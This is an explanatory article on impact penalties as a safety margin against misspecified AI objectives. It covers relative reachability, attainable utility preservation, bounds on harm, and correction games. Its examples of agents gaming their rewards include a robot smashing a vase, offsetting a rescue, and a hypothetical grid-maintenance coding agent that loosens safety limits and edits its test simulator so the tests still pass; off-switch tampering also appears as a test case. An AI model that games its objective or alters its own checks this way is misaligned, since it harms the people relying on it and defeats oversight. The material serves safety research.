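# Impact penalties as a safety margin against misspecified objectives

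## What is an impact penalty, and what is it meant to protect against?

An impact penalty, also called an impact regularizer, is a term that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world or what it will be able to do later. It is meant to protect against harm when designers have given the agent a wrong or unfinished objective and do not know it yet. Such an agent can do a great deal of damage because the damage does not lower its reward. The penalty is a rough, general deterrent to disturbance, so designers need not foresee every harm and penalize each one separately.

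No impact penalty is known to be complete. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) proposed one of the two best-known versions and said it was not a full solution, since there may be bad incentives they had not thought of. Whether an incomplete penalty is still worth having as one layer of protection among several depends a good deal on what the penalty measures and what baseline it measures against.

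### The agent and the vase

Most work on impact penalties comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. A state describes the whole situation at one moment, including where the agent and the furniture are and whether the vase on the floor is intact. At each time step, the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward.

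The agent maximizes the sum of all future rewards, with later ones reduced by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 that is k steps away counts for γ to the power k, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps away counts for 0.729. The value of a state is the largest discounted sum the agent can expect from it. The Q-value is a related number for a state and an action together, which the podcast AXRP (2021) describes as a measure of how good the agent's prospects for its goal are once it has chosen that action in that state.

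Suppose designers want a robot to cross a room, and they set a reward of 1 for reaching the far side. A vase stands on the direct path. Discounting makes an early arrival worth more than a late one, so the robot scores highest by walking straight through the vase. A robot that learns to do this has learned correctly from a faulty reward. The designers' true objective includes keeping the vase intact, along with many other things they would never think to write down. The proxy objective they gave the robot includes only the crossing. Any gap between the two objectives is a misspecification.

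*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) builds this gap into a set of small test environments. Besides a reward function, each environment has a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures whether the agent complies with the intended safe behavior. The difficulty is that nobody has the performance function written down outside a test environment.

The broken vase is a side effect, which Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defines as a disruption of the environment that is unnecessary for achieving the objective. A good penalty should let a robot break eggs to make an omelette, because the task requires it. Breaking the vase is unnecessary because the robot can cross the room by walking around it, which takes only a second or two longer.

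If the designers think of the vase beforehand, they can attach a negative reward to breaking it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that this approach does not scale, because an agent could do too many other kinds of damage, such as shorting electrical sockets or damaging walls. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment effectively gives no weight to the rest, so an agent that optimizes it may cause major disruption for even a tiny gain on the task. The paper also gives two reasons to hope for a general remedy. Side effects are similar across very different tasks (knocking over furniture is bad for nearly all of them), and they tend to be negative on average, because they disturb a status quo that people have already arranged to suit themselves.

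### Reward minus weighted impact

Nearly all the proposals share one form, which Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, wrote out in general terms:

total reward = specified reward − λ × (deviation of the actual state from the baseline state)

The specified reward is the proxy objective, and the rest is the impact penalty. For the penalty, the designers must choose a baseline, a measure of deviation, and a weight λ (lambda).

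An impact penalty measures the agent's impact against a baseline course of events. If the baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, which is the obvious choice, the agent is also penalized for changes it didn't cause, so it has a reason to prevent them. In an example from Krakovna and her coauthors, a conveyor belt in a restaurant carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi would change the starting state irreversibly, so the agent may take the dish off the belt before the customer gets it.

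A better baseline is inaction, the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent isn't penalized for letting it happen. But this baseline creates a different problem. Suppose a vase on the belt will break if it reaches the end, and the agent is rewarded for lifting it off. The vase breaks under inaction, so the agent keeps being penalized for as long as the rescued vase stays whole. Its best plan is to lift the vase off, collect the reward, and put it back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting. The usual fix is the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action only with doing nothing for that one step, so the agent is penalized for each change only once.

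The deviation measure expresses as a number how far the world is from the baseline. One simple measure is how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no larger than for breaking one. Krakovna and her coauthors instead proposed relative reachability, which is the average, over all possible states, of how much less reachable each has become than it would have been under the baseline. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, and breaking a hundred makes far more states unreachable, so the penalty grows with the damage.

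The penalty weight sets how much reward the agent will give up to avoid one unit of measured impact. At a sensible weight, the penalty for breaking the vase is larger than the small gain from the shortcut, while the penalty for making the omelette is smaller than the large reward for finishing it. Finding such a weight is a separate problem.

### Attainable utility preservation, worked through once

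The other well-known version is attainable utility preservation, or AUP, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. Here the designers supply, next to the main reward R, a set of auxiliary goals R₁, R₂ and so on. The agent does not pursue these goals. It only keeps track of how well it could pursue them, and it pays whenever an action changes that. Writing s for the state, a for the action and ∅ for doing nothing:

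PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

AUP reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the Q-value of the action for auxiliary goal i, which is the most the agent could still achieve on that goal after taking the action. Qᵢ(s, ∅) is the same quantity after a step of doing nothing, so the baseline is stepwise inaction. The vertical bars give the absolute difference, so the agent is penalized for becoming more able to reach a goal as well as for becoming less able. Σ sums over all the auxiliary goals. SCALE corrects for the arbitrary units of reward. Without it, multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten would make the penalty ten times as large, even though the action's effect on the world was the same.

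In the room with the vase, suppose that γ = 0.9 and that there are two auxiliary goals. The vase goal gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends with the vase whole. The window goal gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends with the robot at a window, which is two steps to the left of where it starts. The vase is directly in front of the robot, and the far side of the room is just behind the vase. The direct route takes two moves, the first of them through the vase. The only way around the vase is on the window side and takes four moves: one left, two forward and one right.

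If the robot does nothing for a step, the vase goal is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The window goal is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, because its rewards start two steps later. SCALE is the sum of the two, 18.1. The robot's possible first moves compare as follows.

| First move | Vase goal | Window goal | PENALTY | PENALTY / SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk into the vase | 0 | 7.29 | 10 + 0.81 = 10.81 | 0.60 |
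| Step left, around the vase | 10 | 9 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.05 |

Walking into the vase makes the vase goal permanently unachievable, which accounts for almost all of the penalty. The harmless step to the left also adds a small penalty because it brings the robot closer to the window.

The robot's choice depends on the discounted total for each route. Crossing is worth 0.9 by the direct route and 0.729 by the detour, so without a penalty the robot takes the direct route and breaks the vase. The scaled penalties total about 0.69 for the direct route and 0.16 for the detour. With λ = 0.67, the default in the experiments by Turner and his coauthors, the direct route scores 0.9 − 0.46 = 0.44 and the detour scores 0.729 − 0.107 = 0.62, so the robot goes around the vase. In this room, the robot still breaks the vase if λ is below roughly 0.32.

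The example assumes that somebody thought of the vase and wrote an auxiliary goal about it. If designers could always do that, they would hardly need a penalty. *Conservative Agency* provides surprising evidence that they may not have to. Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary goals at random, so the goals carried no information about what the designers wanted, yet five such goals were enough to produce careful behavior in their small gridworlds. Their explanation is that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go along with the ability to achieve others. An irreversible change, such as smashing a vase, rules out many possible futures. A randomly chosen goal will usually have depended on some of those futures, and very likely so will the true objective that nobody wrote down.

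### How the idea developed

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) listed avoiding negative side effects as one of five research problems. It suggested defining a penalty on impact by hand or learning one across many tasks, since different tasks can share side effects. A painting robot and a cleaning robot, for example, should both avoid knocking over furniture. The paper also considered penalizing an agent's influence over its surroundings, but showed that empowerment, an existing information-theoretic measure, could be badly suited to this. Empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control what happens, so a button that cuts power to a million houses counts as only one bit, despite its large effect. The paper suggested that the overall approach should prevent or at least limit incidental harm, but would not replace extensive testing.

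Armstrong and Levinstein (2017; paper dated 2015) had a more ambitious aim in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They considered a very powerful AI with a crude goal, such as making paperclips, and hoped that a low-impact version would make a few more paperclips and otherwise leave the world alone. Their utility function, U = u − μR, where R is the penalty and μ is its weight, has the same form as the general formula. Their baseline is the world in which the AI was never turned on. To make that world well defined, they imagined the start signal passing along a wire through an unstable gas, with a tiny chance of interruption.

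One measure of impact proposed in "Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" compares the world in which the AI is switched on with the world in which it is not, using millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The hope was that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them. The paper acknowledges a basic obstacle, which is that every action changes everything a little. An AI that serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits on the morning of a very close election may change who wins, but the paper's view is that a sensible measure should not count that choice of food as high impact.

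Work on impact penalties became experimental in 2018 with relative reachability. Krakovna later said in an AXRP interview that she needed to see what a measure would do in a specific example, because otherwise the idea was not really grounded. Turner's group then introduced AUP and compared it with relative reachability and several modified versions of AUP in five gridworlds. These tested whether the agent would avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, tampering with its own off-switch, offsetting, and interfering with a process already under way. AUP with a planning agent passed all five tests, relative reachability in its original form passed three, and an agent without a penalty passed two. The group attributed AUP's advantage mostly to the stepwise baseline and the absolute value, and expected relative reachability to pass all five once it had both. Later, in *Avoiding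 Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues instead rewarded the agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks.

By 2021 there was enough of this work for Lindner and his coauthors to draw up a list of what remained unsolved:

- Doing nothing is not always a safe baseline. An agent that is driving a car on a highway and suddenly does nothing will probably crash.
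- Some offsetting is good. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping ought to close it again, and the stepwise baseline removes its incentive to do so.
- In a chaotic environment every action has large consequences, so the agent either does nothing or runs with a weight too low to restrain it.
- Delayed effects only show up if the agent simulates the future, and it is unclear what the simulation should assume about its later actions.
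- The usual measures do not distinguish good changes from bad ones. Lindner's group imagines a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of its waste, which may settle on a process that produces less waste but mostly toxic waste.
- The weight is hard to set, and lowering it step by step can jump straight from an idle agent to a dangerous one.

The objection that impact penalties don't distinguish good changes from bad ones has persisted. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, repeat an argument that an AI might notice its actions slightly shifting the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial by comparison if impact were measured by displaced mass. Krakovna herself thinks a useful measure probably has to include some information about what people care about.

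*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to agents built on language models. It keeps the structure of AUP but replaces the Q-values with scores from a panel of overseers, which may be smaller models.

### What its defenders claim

People who favor impact penalties want different things from them. In the series of posts that includes *Understanding Recent Impact Measures*, Barnett (2019) distinguished four roles a penalty might play, partly because he suspected that some critics were faulting penalties for not doing something they were never meant to do.

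The first is as a regularizer, which in statistics keeps a model from drawing extreme conclusions from thin evidence. Here the AI has some estimate of what people value, and the penalty keeps it from reshaping the world based on that estimate until the evidence is good. Barnett pictures a system that begins with the laundry and the dishes and only much later runs a company. The penalty could also serve as a safety protocol, used during training and testing, when nobody yet knows what a new system will do, and removed from the version that people eventually use. Or it could be an influence limiter, a permanent part of an AI built for a narrow job, such as answering questions without rearranging the world to do so. Finally, even if no one ever deploys a penalty, the research might bring conceptual clarity by giving people exact terms for what it means for an AI to affect them. Barnett did not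 claim that the work was especially tractable or important, and said he only wanted to gather the strongest arguments for it.

In three of these roles, the penalty is meant to protect against something, and what they have in common is close to Krakovna's account of her own work. On AXRP she described research on side effects as the pursuit of "minimalistic value alignment". Human values are complicated and may be very hard to specify in full, but it could be easier to capture low impact as a general rule of thumb about what people do not want. An agent that follows this rule may still fail to do what its designers hoped for, but it would at least not turn everything into paperclips. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post on DeepMind's experiments, states the hope a little more exactly, saying that it may be difficult to guarantee that an agent learns the right goal and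 more feasible to keep that goal within reach.

Proponents of impact penalties accept that the proxy objective will be wrong somewhere and that the penalty will miss some harms. They claim that adding the penalty will still reduce the damage the agent does and leave its designers better placed to fix the mistake.

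## How does a penalty limit the damage from a wrong objective?

A penalty limits damage because the agent can always do nothing and incur no penalty. It will only choose a plan whose extra proxy reward, compared with doing nothing, at least offsets the penalty for its impact. Because the available proxy reward is limited, the measured impact the agent will cause is also limited, whatever is wrong with the proxy objective.

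### The basic bound

Write R(a) for the proxy reward of a plan a, I(a) for its measured impact and ∅ for doing nothing. The agent chooses the plan with the highest R(a) − λ × I(a). Under an inaction baseline, doing nothing has no measured impact, so it scores R(∅). The agent will therefore choose plan a only if

R(a) − λ × I(a) ≥ R(∅), which is the same as I(a) ≤ (R(a) − R(∅)) / λ

Let B be the largest gain in proxy reward that any plan offers over doing nothing. Then the plan the agent chooses has a measured impact of at most B/λ.

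Getting from impact to harm takes one more step. Harm here means how much worse the plan leaves things than doing nothing would, judged by the true objective. If harm is never more than L times measured impact, then

harm ≤ L × B / λ

Suppose an agent can earn between 0 and 1 unit of reward per step and γ = 0.9. Its discounted total reward, and therefore B, is at most 10. With λ = 5, the agent will accept at most 2 units of impact, because the penalty for any more would exceed the most it could gain. If L = 3, the harm is at most 6. Doubling λ to 10 halves this bound to 3.

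The ceiling is often loose, but a penalty restrains an agent much more tightly when there is a lower-penalty way to do the same job. In the example of the robot and the vase, the largest proxy gain was 0.9 and the weight was 0.67, so the bound allows a scaled penalty of up to 0.9/0.67 = 1.34. Walking through the vase has a penalty of only about 0.69, so the bound alone does not rule it out. The robot avoids the vase because it can take a detour, which earns 0.729 at a penalty of 0.16. By the same algebra, the robot will prefer another plan to the detour only if that plan's penalty is at most 0.16 + (0.9 − 0.729)/0.67, or about 0.42, which is less than the penalty for breaking the vase.

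### What has to be true of B and L

The designers choose λ, but B depends on the proxy objective. If a plan can earn unlimited proxy reward, no weight is high enough. On the AI Alignment Forum, Donald Hobson imagined a plan with an impact of 10^50 and a utility of 10^1000, which an agent would choose at any ordinary weight. Hobson preferred a hard constraint on impact. Turner, who posts there as TurnTrout, answered that this utility lies between 0 and 1. B is then at most 1, so the agent's impact is at most 1/λ.

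A hard constraint has the advantage that the bound on harm doesn't depend on B. If the agent may not exceed an impact of c, harm is at most L × c, however large the proxy reward. Turner granted that the condition for a constraint to work is simple: the lowest-impact catastrophe must have 1 + α times the impact of the lowest-impact reasonable plan, for some margin α. He still thought there were good theoretical reasons to prefer a penalty.

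The argument depends mainly on L being finite, which means that no plan available to the agent does great harm with a measured impact near zero. The measure can be inaccurate in some ways and still meet this condition. It can count any number of harmless changes as impact, although the agent will then be less useful. It can also underrate every harm by a factor of ten, as long as the designers use an L ten times as large. But if even one available plan does harm at a measured impact of zero, no finite L is large enough, and a capable optimizer may find that plan. The designers also have to establish L for every plan the agent could find, without being able to write down the true objective that defines harm.

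The bound also limits harm only relative to doing nothing. For the car on the highway, doing nothing means a crash, so a plan only slightly worse than that is still a disaster.

### What an incomplete objective costs without a penalty

How much the bound is worth depends on what the agent would do without it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this by describing the world as a list of attributes that people want more of. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. People's true utility depends on all the attributes, but the robot's proxy utility depends on only some of them. The robot raises its proxy utility in small steps until no further increase is possible.

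The first theorem is that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could score higher by lowering it and spending the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, so the process would not have converged. The robot lowers the omitted attributes only because they use resources that it can spend on the proxy.

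One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. As the system optimizes this proxy, true utility rises at first, levels off, and then drops below where it started. The same eventually happens with any other pair of attributes in the proxy.

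Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a necessary and sufficient condition for the loss to be unlimited, meaning that for any incomplete proxy and any level of utility, however low, the robot ends up below that level if the lower bound on an omitted attribute is low enough. The condition is that, for every u, the set of states that are within the available resources and worth at least u to people is compact. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that either needs too many resources or is worth less than u. The condition holds if each attribute has diminishing returns, with the utility gained per unit of resources tending to zero, provided that utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute and that the resources needed per unit increase in an attribute never approach zero.

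The condition about the floor matters, as an example in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows. True utility is x + y, neither attribute can fall below 0, and resources require that 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. A robot that maximizes only x ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. If both attributes started at 3, utility has fallen from 6 to 4.25. If both started at 2, utility has risen from 4 to 4.25, even though y, which the proxy left out, is now 0. Both cases meet the compactness condition, so that condition does not by itself show that optimizing a proxy makes people worse off. Neth also points out that the condition excludes any utility function with a lower limit, although optimizing a proxy can be harmful under those too. The theorem shows that an incomplete proxy can lead to unlimited loss, but not that every incomplete proxy does.

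Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose an idealized impact penalty as a remedy. The robot must keep every attribute its proxy omits at its starting level, and the proxy must score the remaining attributes as people would value them with the omitted ones at that level. Any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility, so the robot can optimize the proxy without limit.

They acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot leave a large set of unlisted attributes alone, and that restricting changes to the overall state of the world, as existing methods do, will probably remain hard to do robustly. The model also makes the remedy look easier than it is, because only the robot can change anything in it. If people were also acting, a robot that had to hold attributes at their starting values would have a reason to interfere with them, as the agent did when it took the sushi off the belt.

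### How much a leaky penalty still protects

Real penalties will not keep the omitted attributes exactly constant, so it matters how quickly the protection weakens as those attributes change. Suppose there are four goods, starting at 1 unit each, and enough resources for 4.4 units in total. True value is the sum of the natural logarithms of the four amounts, so it starts at 0, and each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. The proxy counts only the first two goods. The agent takes as much of the other two as the penalty allows, adds the 0.4 units of unused resources, and splits everything evenly between the first two.

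| Omitted goods held at | Each counted good | Change in proxy value | Change in true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | +0.36 | +0.36 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | +0.67 | +0.23 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | +0.94 | −0.08 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | +1.48 | −3.12 |
| 0.01 | 2.19 | +1.57 | −7.64 |

An agent with the true objective would make 1.1 of each good, and people would gain 0.38. With the wrong objective but perfect protection of the omitted goods, they gain 0.36. If the penalty lets a fifth of each omitted good disappear, they still gain 0.23. People break even when the omitted goods fall to about 0.64, and at 0.6 they are slightly worse off than without the agent. With no protection, the omitted goods go to zero and true value falls without limit, while the proxy gains at most about 1.58.

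A leak can come from a measure that records only part of each loss. When each counted good stands at 1.2, moving more resource into them raises the proxy by 1/1.2, or about 0.83, per unit. If the penalty weight is 1 and the measure records every unit lost, each unit moved adds 1 to the penalty, so the agent leaves the omitted goods alone. A measure that records 90% of each loss protects them just as well. If it records 71%, the agent keeps taking from the omitted goods until the rate of gain falls to 0.71, which leaves them at 0.8. At 62.5%, they end at 0.6, and below about 45% the agent takes everything from them. In this example, the measure can miss a third of every loss and still leave people slightly better off. With a lower weight, it would have to record more of each loss to do so.

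No single L works for the whole example, because losing the last of a good is infinitely bad. But a finite L is enough while the omitted goods stay above 0.6, because the harm from losing them then averages no more than 1.28 per unit lost. The penalty has to keep the agent in that range.

### When the objective leaves nothing out

Protection is still needed when the objective lists every attribute people care about. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) extends the attribute model to proxies that include all of these attributes but trade them off at different rates than people would. In its example, a restaurant's agent has an objective that increases with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The agent can still spend the entire budget on the cheapest ingredients, because some objectives of this kind are highest there. In general,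 if the possible states have limits, a proxy that increases in every attribute can drive true value down to a given level exactly when some state is worth that little and offers no way to improve one attribute without worsening another.

Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that agree with people about nearly every state. At a railway junction with two trains and two switches, people rate letting both trains go straight at 0.9, turning only one at 0.7 or 0.4 depending on which train turns, and turning both at 0, because that causes a crash. A proxy could match the first three values but rate the crash at 1. An agent that maximized this proxy would crash the trains, even though the proxy is right about three of the four states. Cross and colleagues show that when the possible states form a continuum, such a proxy exists however strict the test of agreement is, because the error can be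 confined to a range of states too narrow to affect the test result.

These results show that such proxies exist but not how likely training is to produce one, and Cross and colleagues say one of their own constructions is not particularly natural. The junction is also a good case for an impact penalty. If doing nothing sends both trains straight on, the agent gains only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 by crashing them. If the measure counts the crash as one unit of impact, any weight above 0.1 prevents it, and the designers don't need to know which state the proxy gets wrong.

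### Why catastrophe takes competence

The results so far concern worlds with a handful of attributes or switches. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that giving a fixed objective to a very capable agent in a complex environment tends to end in catastrophe. The paper covers consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. One example is rewarding an agent for curing cancer, which is attractive because designers can do it without knowing the cure.

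Their definition of catastrophe uses two reference points. The first is the contemporary value, which is the highest true value we can expect from an agent whose behavior reflects no information about its environment or about what people want. An untrained neural network controlling a humanoid robot is close to such an agent. The robot falls over and lies there, and the world stays about as good as it was. The second is the primordial value, which is the highest true value we can expect from an agent that knows its environment and maximizes a reward unrelated to what people want. If a superintelligent robot maximized a random function of its camera images, it would use all its power to produce high-scoring images, and the resulting world might look nothing like ours. The designers set a safety threshold between the two values, no lower than the primordial value plus half a standard deviation,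 and count any performance below it as catastrophic.

An agent that knows nothing is safe under this definition, because ruining a complex system takes skill. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get a single code change accepted. Now suppose it is very capable and its objective rewards fewer outages and good results in periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then changes the simulator so that the code still passes the tests. Both scores improve, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The designers could fix this flaw once they knew about it, but there are too many possible flaws to rule out in advance.

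Marklund and colleagues turn this last point into a theorem about information. Any proxy objective comes from something the designers supplied, such as code or a set of human judgments, and one can count the bits it conveys about the true objective. For an agent that maximizes the proxy to stay above the safety threshold, they prove that

bits needed ≥ (1 / p) × D

Here p is the attainability of outcomes, which is the best chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that a fully informed agent has of bringing about any one outcome. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coin flips, a standard measure of how much their probability distributions differ. One coin lands heads with a probability equal to the safety threshold, and the other with a probability equal to the primordial value plus half a standard deviation. If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about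 2.3 bits. If the agent can attain an outcome only one time in a million, the designers need to supply at least 2.3 million bits.

The factor 1/p appears because describing one safe outcome doesn't help if the agent can't reach it. The designers in effect need to list enough safe outcomes that at least one will turn out to be reachable. For the coding agent, an outcome is a full record of future prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

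This figure rests on the strong assumption that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Real preferences have patterns, so someone who learns that people hate one blackout can guess how they would feel about the next. A second version of the theorem allows for groups of outcomes that people value equally, and the factor 1/p stays just as large if all the outcomes in a group are attainable in the same environments. But the groups are still unrelated to each other, and the paper leaves other kinds of generalization for later work. The theorem is convincing about how the difficulty grows when preferences have little pattern, but much less convincing as an estimate of the difficulty for human values. It also applies only to an objective that the designers fix at the start and never correct.

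### The right amount of constraint

If designers cannot supply that much information, they can still make the agent optimize less hard. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law, using an agent that chooses a probability for each policy, a policy being a complete way of behaving. The agent maximizes

pressure × (expected proxy reward) − (divergence from a reference mix of policies)

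The reference mix gives equal probability to all the policies that look best before anyone knows anything about the environment or people's preferences. The theorem is that, however few bits the designers can convey, some proxy objective and some level of pressure make the agent do better than the contemporary value. The theorem requires only that some policies in the reference mix may turn out to be better than others. The paper writes λ for the pressure. A higher λ means a weaker penalty, because dividing the formula by λ gives the proxy reward minus a penalty with a weight of 1/λ.

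Suppose the reference mix contains 5,000 useless policies, each with a proxy reward and a true value of 0, and 5,000 useful ones, for which both are 1. It also contains one exploit, with a proxy reward of 5 and a true value of −1. Under the formula, the agent does best by multiplying each policy's original probability by e^(pressure × proxy reward) and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

| Pressure | Chance of a useful policy | Chance of the exploit | Expected true value |
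|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.8% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 58% | 34% | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3% | 97% | −0.94 |

A little optimization pressure shifts probability from the useless policies to the useful ones while the exploit is still too rare to matter. Past a certain point, the exploit's higher proxy reward makes up for its rarity, and it gets most of the probability. The best level of pressure lies in between and is easy to overshoot. The theorem proves that a good level exists but does not give the designers a way to find it.

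This kind of limit on capability differs from an impact penalty because the divergence depends only on how far the agent's choices have moved from the reference mix, not on what the policies do to the world. In the example, choosing the exploit with certainty gives a divergence of the natural logarithm of 10,001, about 9.2, whether the exploit deletes a log file or blacks out a region. Choosing one particular useful policy with certainty gives the same divergence. An impact penalty would be very small for deleting the file and very large for the blackout, and the agent could still use all its skill to find the best low-impact plan.

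In practice, designers limit capability by keeping a language model close to its pretrained version during later training, or by stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues describe both as ways of limiting how much the agent learns about its environment, and acknowledge that this also limits how useful it can be. Cross and colleagues favor a similar approach, the quantilizer, which picks an action from the top fraction of options rather than always picking the best one. None of these methods requires a measure of impact, so they do not depend on a finite L. They do depend on the reference behavior being safe and on designers not applying too much optimization pressure. Goldilocks' Law therefore supports the idea that a constrained agent with a poor objective can be worth having, but it is not a theorem about impact penalties.

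### A scale for the bound

In November, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) replaced both reference points in the March definition of catastrophe. The paper called an early version of that definition problematic because it depended on what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve in a given environment. The upper reference point is now the baseline value, the expected true value if nobody deploys the agent. The lower one is the orthogonal value, the true value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences and has the simplest possible description.

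They illustrate the orthogonal value with the computer game Minecraft, where players build things out of blocks. If someone filled every cell of the game's world with a random block, the result would almost certainly contain none of the buildings or parks that a player had spent years on. It would also contain nothing the player especially loathed, so it would be far better than what a malicious agent would make. The gap between the two reference points is roughly what people have gained by shaping the world to suit themselves, plus what they would go on to gain.

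Performance is catastrophic to degree η (eta), a number between 0 and 1, if it falls at least that fraction of the way from the baseline value to the orthogonal value. A robot that knocks over a vase has done harm because it does worse than the baseline, but its performance has fallen only a tiny fraction of the way to the orthogonal value. In a small gridworld example from Marklund and colleagues, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the good state the world is already in, and the other 3.7 comes from the improvements people would go on to make.

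This gives the bound on harm a scale. If an idle agent leaves the world as it would be without the agent, the harm in the bound is a drop below the baseline value. With B = 10, λ = 5 and L = 3, the harm was at most 6. In a world with a gap of 7.8, the agent could therefore undo up to 77% of what people have gained, so the guarantee is weak. Keeping the worst case below 10% would require raising λ to about 39, and the agent would then accept only about a quarter of a unit of impact, perhaps too little to do its job.

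The November paper helps explain how a penalty can protect things that nobody wrote down, though it has no new theorem about when misaligned agents cause catastrophes. The course of events without the agent already suits people, partly because they have arranged it that way and partly, as Marklund and colleagues point out, because they evolved to suit it. Nobody chose the amount of oxygen in the air, for example, but people need it. An inaction baseline ties the agent to that course of events, so the penalty uses information about what people want that nobody had to supply. The March theorem on information assumes that the proxy objective gives the agent no information about its environment beyond what follows from the true objective. A reward with an inaction baseline does not fit that assumption, so the theorem does not establish how many bits the designers of a penalized agent would need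 to supply.

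## How does a penalty leave time for correction?

A penalty leaves time for correction by reducing the agent's reward when it destroys things that its designers may turn out to want. Designers who notice a mistake can replace the objective, but that doesn't undo damage the agent has already done. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues imagine a robotic factory assistant with a faulty reward. If the fault sends the robot to the wrong place, the designers can fix the reward and lose only a few minutes, but even an immediate fix won't repair expensive equipment that the robot has broken.

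On AXRP, Turner described a process in which people give an AI a goal, the AI works out a policy and starts following it, and people see it mess up and correct it. The AI should do well over this whole process, not just until the first correction. That can mean giving up some reward now to make more possible later. How much to give up depends on how likely a correction is.

### Acting on a guess

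*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) models this process as a "delayed specification game" between a human who knows the true objective and an assistant that does not. The assistant starts with a probability distribution D over possible objectives. It learns nothing more and has to act on D alone until a random time step, when the human reveals the true objective in full. From then on, the assistant maximizes that objective.

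A taxi driver between fares has a similar problem. The driver doesn't know who will call next, so it makes sense to wait within easy reach of many likely passengers.

Two quantities matter for what the assistant should do while it waits. The average reward R̄(s) is the reward of state s, averaged over all the objectives in D. The average attainable value V̄(s) is the most the assistant could earn from s under each objective, averaged in the same way. Suppose a customer is equally likely to want a red car or a blue one. If the assistant has already painted the car red, it earns half the full reward on average, but if the car is unpainted, it can still earn the full reward whichever color the customer wants.

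Theorem 3.7 shows that the value of a way of waiting is the sum of what the assistant earns on average before the reveal and what it can still earn afterwards. Apart from a scaling factor, if the reveal comes at step t,

value = R̄(s₀) + γ × R̄(s₁) + … + γ^(t−1) × R̄(s_(t−1)) + γ^t × V̄(s_t)

and the assistant maximizes the average of this over all the times at which the reveal might come. If every state has the same average reward, D gives no guidance about what to do now, and the assistant should only preserve its options. In the opposite case, where no state offers better options than any other, it should simply act on its best guess.

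Theorem 3.9 adds the assumption that the human reveals the objective with the same probability p at every step. The average wait is then 1/p steps, so designers who expect to correct an agent after about 20 steps would set p = 0.05. The best way of waiting is now the policy that maximizes an ordinary reward,

R′(s) = (1 − p) × R̄(s) + p × V̄(s)

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ instead of γ. The discount factor is lower because the wait may end at any step, and V̄ already counts everything that happens after it ends. The theorem also makes the game much easier to solve. Planning with hidden information is generally intractable for large problems, but standard methods can find the best policy for an ordinary reward.

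### The weight on keeping options open

Dividing R′ by 1 − p doesn't change which policy is best, and it shows how much the assistant should care about its options:

R̄(s) + p/(1 − p) × V̄(s)

Turner and colleagues rewrite this as an impact penalty, which penalizes the assistant for any shortfall in attainable value compared with a baseline policy. If the correction comes at any given step with probability p, the penalty weight λ is the odds of correction, p/(1 − p). The weight is about 0.11 at p = 0.1, 1 at p = 0.5, and 9 at p = 0.9.

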